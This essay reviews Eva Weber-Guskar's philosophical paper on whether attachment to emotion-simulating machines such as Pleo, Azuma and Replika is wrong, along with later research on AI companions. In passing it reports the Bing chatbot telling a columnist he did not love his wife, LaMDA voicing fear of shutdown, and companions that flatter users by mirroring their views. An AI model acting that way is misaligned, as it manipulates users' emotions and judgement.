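# Eva Weber-Guskar's "How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?" (2021): its arguments and what later work makes of them

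## What the paper asks and what it leaves aside

*How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (2021) is a paper by the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar on whether there is anything wrong with becoming attached to a machine that has no feelings. Philosophers had already debated robots in nursing homes and sex robots. Weber-Guskar chose what she calls a less exciting case: a healthy person at home who grows fond of a robot pet, a hologram or a chatbot and makes it part of daily life. Many people feel that something must be wrong with this. She examines three reasons that could support that feeling and finds all of them weaker than they look: that the person must be deceiving herself, that the affection runs only one way, and that it comes at other people's expense.

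Weber-Guskar has been Heisenberg Professor of Ethics and Philosophy of Emotions in Bochum, Germany, since December 2019, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Profile of Professorship*. She works on theories of the good life, especially the place of time in them, and on the ethics of affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotions. Her open-access paper was published online on 27 May 2021 in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 23, pages 601 to 610). PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists six works that cite it, on subjects including Japanese attitudes to medical AI and whether destroying a beloved robot could count as a hate crime. The list omits Tuschling and Weber-Guskar's *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, which also cites the paper.

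### What an EAI is

Weber-Guskar writes about what she calls "emotionalized AI systems", or EAI, which their makers design and train to elicit emotions in people, to recognise people's emotions and, sometimes, to simulate emotions. Such a system might have a smile, a charming voice or a way of reading faces. She writes "emotionalized" rather than "emotional" to mark the difference between what these systems can do and what humans can do, since "emotional" would imply that the machine feels something.

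Systems recognise emotions from sensor data, such as camera images of the face, microphone recordings of the voice, and electrode readings of heart rate and sweat. Engineers rely heavily on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose tradition treats six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise) as having fairly clear facial expressions across cultures. Envy and hope are harder to measure because they have no typical facial expression. Weber-Guskar notes that a growing number of critics doubt whether Ekman's scheme is a reasonable basis for the engineering at all.

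Weber-Guskar says that emotionalized AI has no consciousness or emotions. She assumes this without arguing for it, and the rest of the paper depends on it, since her question is about attachment to something that feels nothing. Someone who suspects that chatbots do feel disagrees with her about that assumption, which is a separate issue from the one she examines.

Weber-Guskar considers only those EAI systems that were already on the market and whose only function is to interact socially with people, which she calls "personal AI systems". She leaves aside Paro, a robotic plush seal, and Pepper, a plastic robot about the size of a toddler, because they are used for particular tasks in care homes.

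### Karen, Cheng and Lydia

Weber-Guskar invents three people, each with some basis in fact. One of them, Karen, lives with her boyfriend in a city apartment. She loves pets but does not want to keep an animal in such a small place, so she buys a mini robot dinosaur. She calls it Pleo, "feeds" it with energy, plays with it and tells her friends about its funny or bad behaviour. A friend's child annoys Karen by teasing it, then accidentally breaks it. Karen is upset and then very sad. The friend promises to buy a new one the next day, but Karen does not want one, because she had a personal relationship with this dinosaur and does not think it can be replaced like a broken toaster.

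Karen's model is Kate Darling, who studies how people behave towards robots and lives with robot pets. Pleo was a real product, and Darling (2021) describes getting one in 2008 in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*. It had a camera in its snout, microphones, touch sensors and a tilt sensor that made it squirm and whimper when someone held it up by the tail. Darling urged a friend to try this. Although she knew what the toy would do, she found herself telling him to put it down and then petting it to make it feel better.

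Some years later Darling and Hannes Gassert, a conference organiser, gave five Pleos to about thirty people at a workshop in Geneva. They let the groups name and dress the robots, then told everyone to hit them. Nobody would do more than tap one on the back. One participant finally took a hatchet to his own group's dinosaur, but only after the organisers threatened to destroy all five. Darling herself says that this was not science, and the participants had known their robots for under an hour, but it makes Karen's reaction easier to believe.

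Cheng lives alone, has a job, gets along with his colleagues and sees friends. He acquires a hologram called Azuma, and at first he just finds it amusing that "someone" asks him in the morning how he slept, sends him messages during the day and has music playing in the apartment when he comes home. After a while he gets more serious about her. When a technical problem stops Azuma working for a few days, he becomes very nervous and misses her little chats.

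Weber-Guskar says only that the media had reported on a real man. The details fit Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese school administrator whom Suzuki (2018), in *Crazy in love?*, interviewed for the news agency AFP. Kondo had been living for some months with a hologram of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, displayed in a $2,800 desktop device. The hologram woke him in the morning and turned on the lights when he phoned to say he was on his way home. The name Azuma probably comes from Azuma Hikari, a character that Gatebox, the device's maker, also sold. Morris (2016), in *The Creepy Virtual Assistant That Embodies Japan’s Biggest Problems*, describes a promotional video in which this character texts a young man at work to "Come home early."

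If Kondo is the model for Cheng, the fictional story is much milder than the real one. Kondo spent two million yen on a wedding to Miku and told Suzuki that he could not imagine dating a human woman. Cheng does not marry, and Azuma has not taken anyone's place. The milder story suits Weber-Guskar because she wants to leave out love and serious friendship. It also means that a conclusion about Cheng does not carry over to Kondo.

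Weber-Guskar describes Lydia, a single woman living in New York. In April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, Lydia is one of half a million people who download Replika, a chatbot advertised as an AI companion "Always on your side". Confined to her small apartment, she still phones friends and family occasionally, but she talks to Replika in a special way about her problems, anxieties and hopes. The chats become more profound, and she looks forward to them. After feeling quite depressed for some weeks, she is in a better mood. Weber-Guskar rates the app well above the early chatbot ELIZA and far below the AI in the film *Her*.

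Weber-Guskar stipulates that all three are "completely healthy and sane", chose their machine on their own and have other people in their lives. This fits Lydia a little awkwardly, given the lockdown and the weeks of low mood. Presumably Weber-Guskar means that Lydia is not a patient and does not depend on the app because of some special need.

### An individual affective relationship

Weber-Guskar calls what these people have with their machines an "individual affective relationship". It holds between two entities and develops as they interact over time. The interaction has to be mutual, so that each side acts and reacts. The definition does not require the feelings to be mutual, so one of the two entities could be a machine.

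The relationship is individual when the two sides interact using specific personal knowledge about each other. For a machine, this means storing information about the person and using it later, as Replika does with Lydia's earlier conversations. Pleo is harder to classify. Its makers advertised a personality that experience would shape, and Darling thought that her dinosaur and her neighbour's did come to behave differently, hers complaining when left alone while the other explored. But she adds that the programming left a lot to the owners' imaginations.

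A relationship is affective when the person has positive feelings for the partner and lasting emotional dispositions grow out of them, such as enjoying time together, or being happy when the partner is doing well and sad when she is not. A passing pang of sympathy is not enough. The people in Geneva who could not bring themselves to hit a Pleo had feelings about it but hardly a relationship with it. Cheng, who misses Azuma for days, has the kind of disposition Weber-Guskar means. Her example of being happy or sad for the partner looks odd here, since things never go well or badly for an EAI. She returns to this when she discusses whether affection must be mutual.

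### What she sets aside

Weber-Guskar asks whether there is any fundamental objection to having such a relationship with an EAI. She narrows the question considerably to justify the word "fundamental."

Weber-Guskar considers only what having the relationship necessarily implies and sets aside contingent consequences and circumstances. Suppose a company shuts down its chatbot and leaves thousands of users grieving. That is bad, but another company might have kept the service going, so it does not count against the relationship as such. By contrast, if nobody could be attached to a machine without believing something false about it, the relationship would be flawed in every case, however well the company behaved. This restriction makes the question clearer, but a kind of relationship could pass her test and still turn out badly for most of the people who try it.

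She also asks about machines as an addition to human relationships. In her view, critics such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and, more mildly, Sherry Turkle tend to argue or insinuate that machines may replace people, which she regards as a very extreme case. A 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people provides some evidence on how extreme it is. In the survey, 33% said they had an AI companion and around 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes 404 Media. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 26% of respondents have both, which is nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. Cheng and Lydia are typical in that respect. The survey doesn't show whether the companion takes up time that would otherwise have gone to the friend.

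Weber-Guskar borrows arguments from the literature on care robots but applies them to independent, healthy people rather than people in care. When a nursing home gives Paro to a patient, someone else has made the choice, whereas Karen bought her dinosaur herself. The patient may also be vulnerable or confused about what Paro is.

She also leaves out misuse, such as the danger that somebody manipulates people through their emotional dependence on a machine. Treating this as a separate question is reasonable, but it may be hard to keep separate with a commercial companion, because a company that profits from its users' attachment can exploit it without doing anything unusual.

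The last distinction is between moral and ethical objections. Weber-Guskar uses "morality" for the demands and expectations that people have of one another about how to treat each other, and "ethics" for rules and advice on how to live a good human life, though many philosophers use the two words interchangeably. If, because of Pleo, Karen neglected someone who had a claim on her, that person could complain, and the objection would be moral. If she were only fooling herself, she might be living less well than she could, but it would be hard to say whom she had wronged. An ethical objection can be sound without giving anyone the right to demand that she stop.

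### What she claims

Weber-Guskar's thesis is that the justifications for the common intuition against these relationships "are not as strong as they seem at first sight". She thinks each of the three arguments has at least one premise that is unconvincing or at least debatable. She defends such relationships against these arguments without recommending them. Even if she is right about all three, the relationships might be objectionable for some other reason. She says it would be "another endeavor" to argue positively that particular emotions towards an EAI are appropriate.

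She words her conclusion a little more strongly, saying there is "not much that speaks against" an affective relationship with such a system. That follows only if the three arguments are the main ones available, and she offers them as a structured overview without trying to show that the list is complete. She also doesn't say that an EAI is as good a partner as a person. She warns that people need to keep the difference in mind, or they may be disappointed or slide into self-deception after all.

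The unease Weber-Guskar started from has not gone away. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support. But this is a judgement about consequences, so someone could share it and still accept every step of her argument.

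### The 2024 book and the newer machines

Weber-Guskar wrote about the wider field in *Gefühle der Zukunft* ("Feelings of the Future"), a book for general readers published by Ullstein in 2024. Its introduction is available online from bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. She divides the subject by whose feelings are at stake. "My feelings" is about self-tracking and whether it leads to self-knowledge. "Your feelings" is about cameras and software that read other people's emotions, with privacy as the main worry. "Our feelings" covers relationships with chatbots and so continues the 2021 paper. In the fourth chapter, she asks whether AI could have feelings of its own and argues that we should not try to build machines that do.

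In the introduction she recalls thinking, in the spring of 2023, that the excitement about large language models had settled on the wrong object. People were asking whether these systems had feelings, when their developers had built them purely to process language. Barely a year later this was out of date. With the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, she writes, language models merged with affective computing: the system had an expressive voice with a charming laugh, and it could pick up hints of a user's feelings from the face through a camera and respond to them. She had expected this, only not so soon. (Replika, which she had counted as an EAI in 2021, was already a language system with an emotional purpose. The change was that a general assistant now had such abilities too.)

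She also describes a conversation there that bears on her earlier distinction between patients and healthy adults. The roboticist Maja Matarić builds smiling robots to motivate people through therapy and rehabilitation, and is optimistic about them. But over coffee after a talk, Matarić called social chatbots very bad for young people, who are already online too much. Weber-Guskar asks why an emotional machine should be fine for the sick but a problem for the healthy, if the basic question in both cases is how far we should get emotionally entangled with machines.

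The paper's 2021 examples, a rubber-skinned toy, a hologram in a capsule and a chat app that people mostly typed to, now look modest. By June 2025 roughly half a billion people had downloaded chatbots made for emotional and social support, according to Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025). *Digital Companionship*, by Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, and that it now offers voice calls, augmented reality and a memory of past conversations. Manoli and her co-authors surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets mainly for practical tasks. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for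 a time. General assistants like ChatGPT fall outside Weber-Guskar's class of systems whose only function is social, but people plainly get attached to them. Downes (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, quotes Elon University researchers who found that many people who begin using AI for personal purposes develop "something that looks and feels like a relationship".

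## Must someone attached to a machine be deceiving themselves?

Cheng gets a message from Azuma saying that she is looking forward to his coming home. He knows that nothing in the device looks forward to anything. If the message touches him anyway, some part of him may seem to believe it. Weber-Guskar builds the first of her three arguments on this thought. She uses "self-delusion" for what philosophers usually call self-deception, which means holding a false belief that one also, in some way, knows to be false. Her argument runs as follows.

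- P1. To have an affective relationship, a person must believe that the other side has emotions.
- P2. EAI systems can recognise, react to and simulate emotions, but they have none.
- P3. So when a person has such a relationship with an EAI, either someone else has deluded her about what it can do or she has deluded herself.
- P4. Delusion and self-delusion are wrong, morally or ethically.
- C1. So an affective relationship with an EAI is wrong.

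P3 is labelled a premise, but it is a conclusion from P1 and P2, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of those two or find a gap in the inference. There is a small gap, because people can hold a false belief without anyone, themselves included, having deceived them. In *Gefühle der Zukunft*, Weber-Guskar recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer to whom the language system LaMDA described a "deep fear" of being switched off. Lemoine took this seriously enough to hire a lawyer for it. He may have been wrong, but he drew his conclusion from some evidence, and it isn't obvious that anybody had tricked him or that he was fooling himself.

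This gap does not help Karen, Cheng or Lydia, because Weber-Guskar stipulates that the seller has not misled them and that they understand roughly how their machines work. The only remaining charge against them is that they delude themselves.

### The argument about care robots

Weber-Guskar adapts the argument from Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006). She presents theirs as an argument about Paro, the robotic seal, but the paper covers robots in aged care generally and mentions Paro only in passing. Sparrow and Sparrow hold that robots can at most simulate friendship, love or concern, and that an old person who feels cared for by a robot does so only because she is deluded about what it offers.

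Sparrow and Sparrow think this is bad for Karen in two ways. Failing to see the world as it is counts as a moral failure, though a minor one. More importantly, an illusion does not give people what they want. Most people want to have friends, not merely to believe that they have them, which is why few would swap their lives for a perfect simulation of a better one, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment. But Sparrow and Sparrow most harshly criticize those who want to place robots in caring roles, because these people intend to deceive someone else. That criticism does not apply when Karen buys the dinosaur for herself.

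In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow admit that a robot might amuse people who are not deluded. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but no substitute for human contact. In 2006 they thought that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Chatbot users now stay interested for months, so the comparison seems to underestimate how engaging a machine can be, at least if those users are not deluded.

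Weber-Guskar finds similar reasoning in Oliver Bendel's handbook chapter on sex robots, *Sexroboter aus Sicht der Maschinenethik* (2018). According to her, Bendel wants every robot made for personal relationships to have built-in distancing effects or plain warnings, to remind users from time to time that it is only a machine and cannot share a life with them. He calls the distancing effects *Verfremdungseffekte*, the playwright Bertolt Brecht's term for devices that stop an audience from losing itself in a play.

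The theatrical term fits the argument a little awkwardly. Brecht's audiences never believed that the actors were really dying. They were absorbed in the play, and an interruption can break absorption without correcting a false belief. So if Cheng's affection cooled whenever Azuma announced that she was a projection, this would not prove that he had thought otherwise. Affection that survived the announcements would be decent evidence that it had never depended on a mistake.

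### Imagining that Azuma is waiting

Weber-Guskar's first reply is that Cheng may only be imagining that Azuma has emotions. She borrows the idea of imaginative perception from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who had also applied it to Paro. People who read a novel or watch a film are moved by the story because they perceive the characters as if they were real, feeling beings. Cheng can perceive Azuma in the same way, as longing for him to come home or as happy when they clink glasses, and her smiles and charming messages help him do so. Weber-Guskar argues that this should be no more dubious than crying over a novel.

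She aims this reply at P3, but it actually undermines P1, because it describes an attachment that does not rest on a belief about the partner's feelings. The reply has some merit, since a machine's words can unsettle someone who does not believe them. In the introduction to her later book, Weber-Guskar mentions Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to him and insisted that he did not really love his wife. Roose called the conversation one of the most bewildering experiences of his career, though presumably he did not think that the chatbot had fallen in love with him.

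Weber-Guskar then raises doubts about her own reply. People step out of their daily routine to enjoy novels and films at set times, whereas Azuma is part of Cheng's routine. Readers also cannot interact with Anna Karenina or change what she does, but Azuma does what Cheng asks, and Replika builds on what Lydia told it last time. Living with something like this involves a person's own emotions and changes them over time. So perhaps nobody can keep up the imagining constantly, or perhaps some people can, but what they are doing is hard to distinguish from self-delusion. She suggests that it may take a talent for complex play all day long, and leaves it as an empirical question whether anyone has that talent.

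The point about interaction seems the weaker of the two. Children talk to dolls, and adults spend hours in role-playing games with characters who reply, and nobody thinks them deluded. The point about time is harder to dismiss. Weber-Guskar adds in a footnote that the imagining might come more easily in short sessions, such as a patient's weekly hour with Paro. Oddly, her reply would then work best for the patient, who may not fully understand what Paro is, and worst for the healthy people at home whom she set out to defend.

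Fictionalists about chatbots, who regard people's dealings with these systems as a kind of make-believe, can answer the worry about all-day play. The worry assumes that Cheng must keep imagining things in his head all day, but make-believe can also consist in what a person does. When Cheng says "I'm home", pours a drink and waits for an answer, he need not be thinking anything in particular about Azuma's inner life. Habits like that aren't tiring, and they don't have to fill the day. A fan of a sitcom can wonder now and then what the characters are up to without thinking about them all week.

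This helps with the worry that nobody could keep up the pretence, but less with the worry about self-delusion, because a habitual pretence looks just like a belief from the outside. To tell them apart, one would have to see what Cheng does when something depends on which it is. When Azuma breaks down, does he call the manufacturer, or does he worry that she is in pain? Would he turn down a work trip so that she won't be lonely? Even large sacrifices of time or money can mislead, since people make them for hobbies too. Kondo's expensive wedding does not settle what he believed about Miku. Fictionalism only describes what people are doing, so someone can accept it and still think that the make-believe is bad for them.

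Weber-Guskar kept the idea of fiction but seems to have become warier of it. The third chapter of her 2024 book is subtitled "Of illusions, fictions and emotional repertoires", and the heading of its last section begins with "Dangers of fiction".

### The intentional stance

Her other reply to P3 draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone takes this stance towards a system when they ascribe beliefs, desires and emotions to it because that is the best way to predict and explain its behaviour. A chess player does this when she says that the computer wants to protect its queen, and she does not have to decide what is going on inside it. In the same way, Karen can say that Pleo is bored and correctly predict that it will step on her foot.

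This reply, too, challenges a different premise from the one Weber-Guskar names. It accepts P1, since Karen does believe that Pleo has emotions in a thin sense, but denies P2 in that same sense. Whether the reply works then depends on whether the thin sense is the one that matters to the person. If Cheng likes Azuma's "longing" because it means music and lights when he gets in, he has made no mistake. But if he likes it because he thinks somebody longs for him, he is relying on a belief that is false on Weber-Guskar's own assumption that the system feels nothing. She admits that a system with emotions in this minimal sense may still lack emotions towards its partner, and she doesn't argue that it has them. She claims only that the theory is a promising resource.

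Díaz and Blatter's *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* makes the approach more plausible in one respect. It argues that whether an emotional expression is genuine does not by itself settle whether anyone has a reason to respond to it. A child who throws a tantrum because she wants candy for dinner is really angry, but her parents still shouldn't give her candy. If engineers program a robot to frown and then attack whoever is nearest, people should back away when it frowns, whether or not it is angry. The reasons come from whatever tends to accompany the expression. So Karen can sensibly adjust to Pleo's sulking without supposing that Pleo suffers. This doesn't yet give her a reason to be fond of Pleo, though, which is what P1 is about.

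### Is it so bad to fool oneself?

Even if these replies fail and Cheng is fooling himself, Weber-Guskar questions P4. She says self-delusion is at least not bad in the way that deluding others is, because the self-deluded person still knows the truth in some way, while the victim of someone else's deception has lost it completely. She adds that anyone who is not a "total truth-fanatic" might think a happy self-delusion makes for a better life than an unhappy truth.

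The comparison with deceiving others does little to weaken P4, which can be true even if deceiving others is much worse. The point about happiness is stronger, but Sparrow and Sparrow had already given an answer that she does not discuss. If Cheng wants someone who cares about him, a false belief that he has one doesn't give him what he wants, however cheerful it makes him. This won't persuade readers who think that well-being consists in feeling good, though it probably should persuade those who would refuse Nozick's experience machine, at least a little. But that machine would replace a person's whole life, and Cheng has a job and friends, so one can refuse the machine and still see no great harm in a comforting illusion for an hour in the evening.

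Emilia Kaczmarek takes a middle position in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?* The piece summarises her *Journal of Applied Philosophy* article *Self‐Deception in Human–AI Emotional Relations*, which opens with a man who looks at the girlfriend app on his phone and says, "Finally, I'm being understood". She thinks even harmless self-deception of this sort can breach a prima facie duty (one that other considerations may outweigh) to try not to be wrong about oneself and the world. This is partly because an accurate picture helps people meet their other moral aims, but she also thinks being honest with oneself has value for its own sake.

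Yet she holds that the breach will very rarely deserve condemnation. People may be right to tell themselves not to settle for a simulation, but it may not be their place to say this to someone else whom the simulation makes less lonely.

That is a mild verdict, but parts of it raise difficulties for Weber-Guskar. Kaczmarek describes self-deception as desires biasing beliefs. A person could deceive herself in this way without knowing the truth on any level, and then the reassurance that self-deceivers still half know it would not apply to her. Kaczmarek also suggests that blame may be proportional to a person's autonomy and to her cognitive, social and emotional competence. By that standard, Karen, Cheng and Lydia, who are all healthy and independent, have less of an excuse than a confused patient with Paro.

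Even so, her version of P4 is too weak to establish C1. It gives a reason against attachments that rest on self-deception, but she does not think every attachment to a chatbot rests on it.

### A companion that mirrors its user

Besides wrongly believing that the machine feels, users can mistake their own attitudes for the machine's, as Mlonyeni points out in *Personal AI, deception, and the problem of emotional bubbles*. Some newer companions learn to mirror the user's emotional language and attitudes. Mlonyeni calls the result an "emotional bubble", in which users think that something outside them has confirmed their feelings when they have only confirmed them themselves. They also stop encountering attitudes unlike their own, which Mlonyeni expects to cripple their emotional growth. The same can happen with values, so a user who seems to be thinking through a moral question with a partner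 is really doing it alone.

Knowing that the machine has no feelings doesn't protect against this. Suppose Lydia tells Replika about a quarrel with her sister, and the app replies that she was right to be hurt. She may know perfectly well that the app felt nothing and still take the reply as a second opinion. Imaginative perception doesn't help her here, because she is relying on the opinion being independent, not just imagining that it is.

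Weber-Guskar could answer that this is not a fundamental objection in her sense, because Pleo hardly mirrors anyone and a company could build a companion that argues back. That reply is fair, but mirroring is harder to dismiss than most design faults. An individual relationship, as she defines it, requires the machine to use what it has learned about a person, and agreeing with the person is one of the simplest ways to do so.

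### What users believe

Researchers know too little about whether real users think their companions feel. In its account of Kaczmarek's work, Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science news service, says that more empirical research is needed to find out how far people in deep relationships with AI deceive themselves and how far they knowingly engage with a fiction, as in role play.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with a Replika called Jackie. Some had first read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotion, and others that it had no mind or emotion. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Jackie's capacity for experiences such as pain and joy at 2.29 on average, and its capacity for abilities such as planning and remembering at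 3.92. A 15-minute chat is not a relationship, so we can learn little from this about someone like Cheng, but it does suggest that friendly conversation with a chatbot is not enough to persuade most people that it feels.

Another of their results gives P1 limited support. Participants who already thought AI was more capable of feeling also saw more potential for being in tune with Jackie as a companion. Believing that AI can feel may encourage attachment without being necessary for it.

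Banks and Li also review evidence that people may deny that a machine has a mind yet treat it as though it had one. Whether that amounts to self-deception depends on what counts as a belief. Sparrow and Sparrow count even unconscious reactions to a robot's behaviour as delusions. On that view, Kate Darling was deluded when she comforted her Pleo, although she knew how it worked. But then everyone who flinches at a horror film is deluded too, and delusion in this sense is not worth objecting to.

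The question of self-deception matters most for people with an AI partner. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for such people, which has more than 27,000 members. One member announces that a chatbot called Kasper has proposed after five months of dating, and that he chose the ring from photos the member sent him. The post could be read as delusion or, about as easily, as elaborate play. The forum's moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious because they say it derails the community. Members may have agreed to set the question aside, as theatregoers do when they watch a play. Some may also prefer not to hear the answer, and avoiding a question is a common way to maintain a self-deception.

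Pataranutaporn and colleagues also cite earlier research reporting that users often see chatbots as having emotional needs. Someone who feels guilty about closing the app for the night because she thinks the chatbot will miss her looks much more like the person in P3 than Cheng does.

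## Can a relationship be good if only one side feels?

Suppose Cheng knows that Azuma doesn't miss him while he is at work, and he is fond of her anyway. He isn't deceived, but his affection goes to something that will never return it, and many people would call that a poor sort of relationship. Weber-Guskar treats this as her second argument, the argument from lack of mutuality.

Weber-Guskar reaches this question by re-examining P1, the premise that an affective relationship requires the person to believe that the other side has emotions. This could mean that without the belief there is no affective relationship at all, or only that there is no good one. As an ethicist, she reads it the second way. She suspects that people find P1 plausible because they think a good relationship has emotional mutuality, so that if Cheng feels affection for Azuma, Azuma should feel some for him. The argument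 is then about what Azuma feels rather than what Cheng believes.

- P5. A good affective relationship requires emotional mutuality.
- P6. A person and an EAI system cannot have such mutuality.
- C2. So nobody can have a good affective relationship with an EAI system.

The objection is purely ethical in her sense, since Cheng wrongs nobody by being fond of Azuma. Weber-Guskar accepts P6 and rejects P5.

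### Infants and parakeets

Weber-Guskar starts with psychologists, who have studied personal relationships much more than philosophers have. Robert Hinde defines a relationship as a series of interactions between two individuals who know each other, in which earlier interactions affect later ones. Harold Kelley and his colleagues say that two people are in a relationship if a change in either one causes a change in the other. Neither definition requires emotional mutuality.

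These definitions do little to show that a relationship is good, since two neighbours who have feuded for twenty years satisfy both. Weber-Guskar admits that a *good* relationship might still need mutuality. It is also a little unclear whether a chatbot meets Kelley's definition, which requires each side to change the other. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) warns that users may wrongly infer that current companions undergo durable change and come to care about them. But Replika does store what Lydia tells it and use it later, which is probably enough to meet Hinde's definition.

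She relies more on examples. Parents love a newborn who has no comparable feelings for them, and nobody thinks the relationship is worse for it. People have good relationships with severely disabled people who may be unable to have equivalent emotions. People also live happily with parakeets, though we would hardly think a parakeet has feelings for its owner, as we may think a dog does.

Weber-Guskar herself raises the objection that a baby can feel comfort and a parakeet can feel fear, while Pleo can't feel anything. Perhaps the partners in a good relationship don't need matching emotions, but both need to be able to feel something. On this view, the whole point of an affective relationship is that one feeling being has affection for another.

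The examples have another weakness that she does not mention. Loving a baby is good largely because of what it does for the baby, but Cheng's affection does nothing for Azuma. So the examples support one-sided feeling where the other side can benefit, while she needs examples where it can't.

### Being glad that Pleo wags its tail

Weber-Guskar answers the objection by arguing that to have affection for something is to value it as an individual and not merely as a means. Karen values her dinosaur in this way, which is why she turns down an identical new one. Her affection depends on the dinosaur behaving in ways that make her want to spend time with it, but she does not have to think that it feels anything.

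Affection normally brings other emotions with it, such as joy when the other is well and sorrow when something bad happens to it. Some of these emotions make no sense when directed at a machine. To determine which, Weber-Guskar distinguishes an emotion's target, which is what the emotion is about, from its formal object, which is the property that makes the target fitting for that type of emotion. The formal object of fear is danger, while its target might be a wild animal on safari or a maths test at school.

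Suppose Karen comes home and Pleo wags its tail. She can appropriately be glad that it is wagging its tail and that it is responding to her, because both are happening. She can't appropriately be glad that Pleo is happy to see her, because Pleo feels no happiness. When the child breaks Pleo, she can appropriately be sad that it is broken and will never make its funny sounds again, but not that it suffered. This clears up an oddity in Weber-Guskar's definition of an affective relationship, which mentions being happy when the partner is doing well, a part that has to be dropped when the partner is an EAI.

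Karen may feel less affection if she doesn't think her partner is pleased. People like it when a dog wags its tail mostly because they think the dog is pleased. Without that thought, Karen is enjoying a charming movement, which seems closer to liking a toy than to valuing a partner for its own sake. Still, people seem to value unfeeling things for their own sake. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, imagine someone who lovingly restores a car, sells it, and still wants the new owner to look after it.

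If that is right, affection alone can't distinguish Pleo from a car. Weber-Guskar distinguishes them by interaction. We can have an affective *relation* to a car or a piece of clothing, but a *relationship* requires direct, specific exchange and some kind of communication. She later applies this to people who say they are in a relationship with a puppet or the Eiffel Tower and who, in her view, are imagining the other side's part. A car with an advanced chatbot would be different because it could communicate.

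Weber-Guskar accepts that one-sided relationships lack some benefits of mutual ones. Adults value sharing emotions with someone who has felt something similar, moral recognition from a person who is vulnerable too, and the joy and fear of knowing that their partner is free to leave. An EAI can give none of this. It can give entertainment, distraction, beauty, a feeling of being with "someone", a chance to talk over the day, and steady attention while it is running. So she thinks mutuality matters only as a condition for certain benefits, and a relationship without those may have others.

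### What people get from Replika

Weber-Guskar developed this idea in "Reflecting (on) Replika", her chapter in *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (edited by Loh and Loh, 2023; cited by others as 2022). In it, she calls the lack of mutuality the strongest argument against these relationships and distinguishes three possible meanings of "emotional mutuality".

The idea that a good relationship requires mutual feelings could mean that both partners must feel equally strongly, but in many good relationships one loves more than the other. It could also mean that they must have the same kind of feeling, but in some friendships only one admires the other, and caregivers show an empathy that the people in their care may be unable to return. Or it could mean only that each must have some feelings for the other. Weber-Guskar finds it less obvious that a good relationship can do without this, since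 people always have some emotions. She mentions canaries and hamsters, whose emotional capacities are debatable, but concedes that examples will not settle the matter.

Instead she argues that the good relationships we already know don't limit what other kinds there could be, so we should test a new kind by asking whether it provides "relationship goods". These are benefits that people can get only from being in a relationship. She takes the idea from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, whose examples include companionship, intimacy, trust and encouragement.

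Replika seems to offer some of them. According to its makers, about 30 percent of its sentences were scripted, and it generated the rest after learning from the user. It might suggest a breathing exercise to someone under stress, or bring up how they had coped with a similar situation. It asked a lot of questions because its designers modelled it on the conversations people value most, such as those with a friend, therapist or mentor.

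The Replika chapter's evidence that users benefit comes from a 2020 study by Vivian Ta and colleagues, who analysed Google Play Store comments and surveyed users about their experiences. They found four kinds of social support. Users got advice and reassurance at any hour, felt cheered up, reflected on themselves more, and felt less lonely. Reports like these are decent evidence that people feel supported, but weaker evidence that the support could only have come from a relationship, which is what the test requires.

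Weber-Guskar grants that people can generally get information and emotional support outside a relationship, but argues that sensible round-the-clock support for someone's mental health is hard to imagine without steady interaction. Emotional support also tends to work better when it comes from someone who knows the person's history. The argument is plausible for reassurance but less so for introspection, since a diary can help with that.

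Weber-Guskar lists "not feeling alone" as a direct benefit of Replika. She counts companionship, or *not being alone*, only as an indirect benefit, which users get by practising on Replika and then opening up to other people.

### Relationships "with other people"

Gheaus defines relationship goods as goods that people enjoy by being "in relationships with other people". Weber-Guskar quotes these words when she introduces the definition, but when she applies it to Replika ten pages later, she replaces "with other people" with an ellipsis. The omitted words exclude Replika, so extending the definition to machines needs an argument.

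Weber-Guskar has a partial answer. If existing relationships don't limit which new kinds are possible, a definition written with human relationships in mind shouldn't either. But Gheaus may have had a good reason to mention people. She says that relationship goods are often useful but also have constitutive value, meaning that they are themselves part of what makes a life go well. A friend's loyalty plausibly has this kind of value, partly because the friend could have been disloyal. The benefits that Ta and her colleagues found are mostly useful effects. Feeling less lonely is a real benefit, but a pill might have the same effect without supplying a relationship good.

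Weber-Guskar could give up the constitutive value and say only that people benefit from Replika. This would still be enough to reject C2, because in the chapter she defines a good relationship as one from which the parties benefit. But she also counts a relationship as good if it provides any relationship goods, and this standard is too low, because many miserable marriages provide some companionship. She needs to say that the goods outweigh whatever is bad about the relationship, and a list of benefits can't show that.

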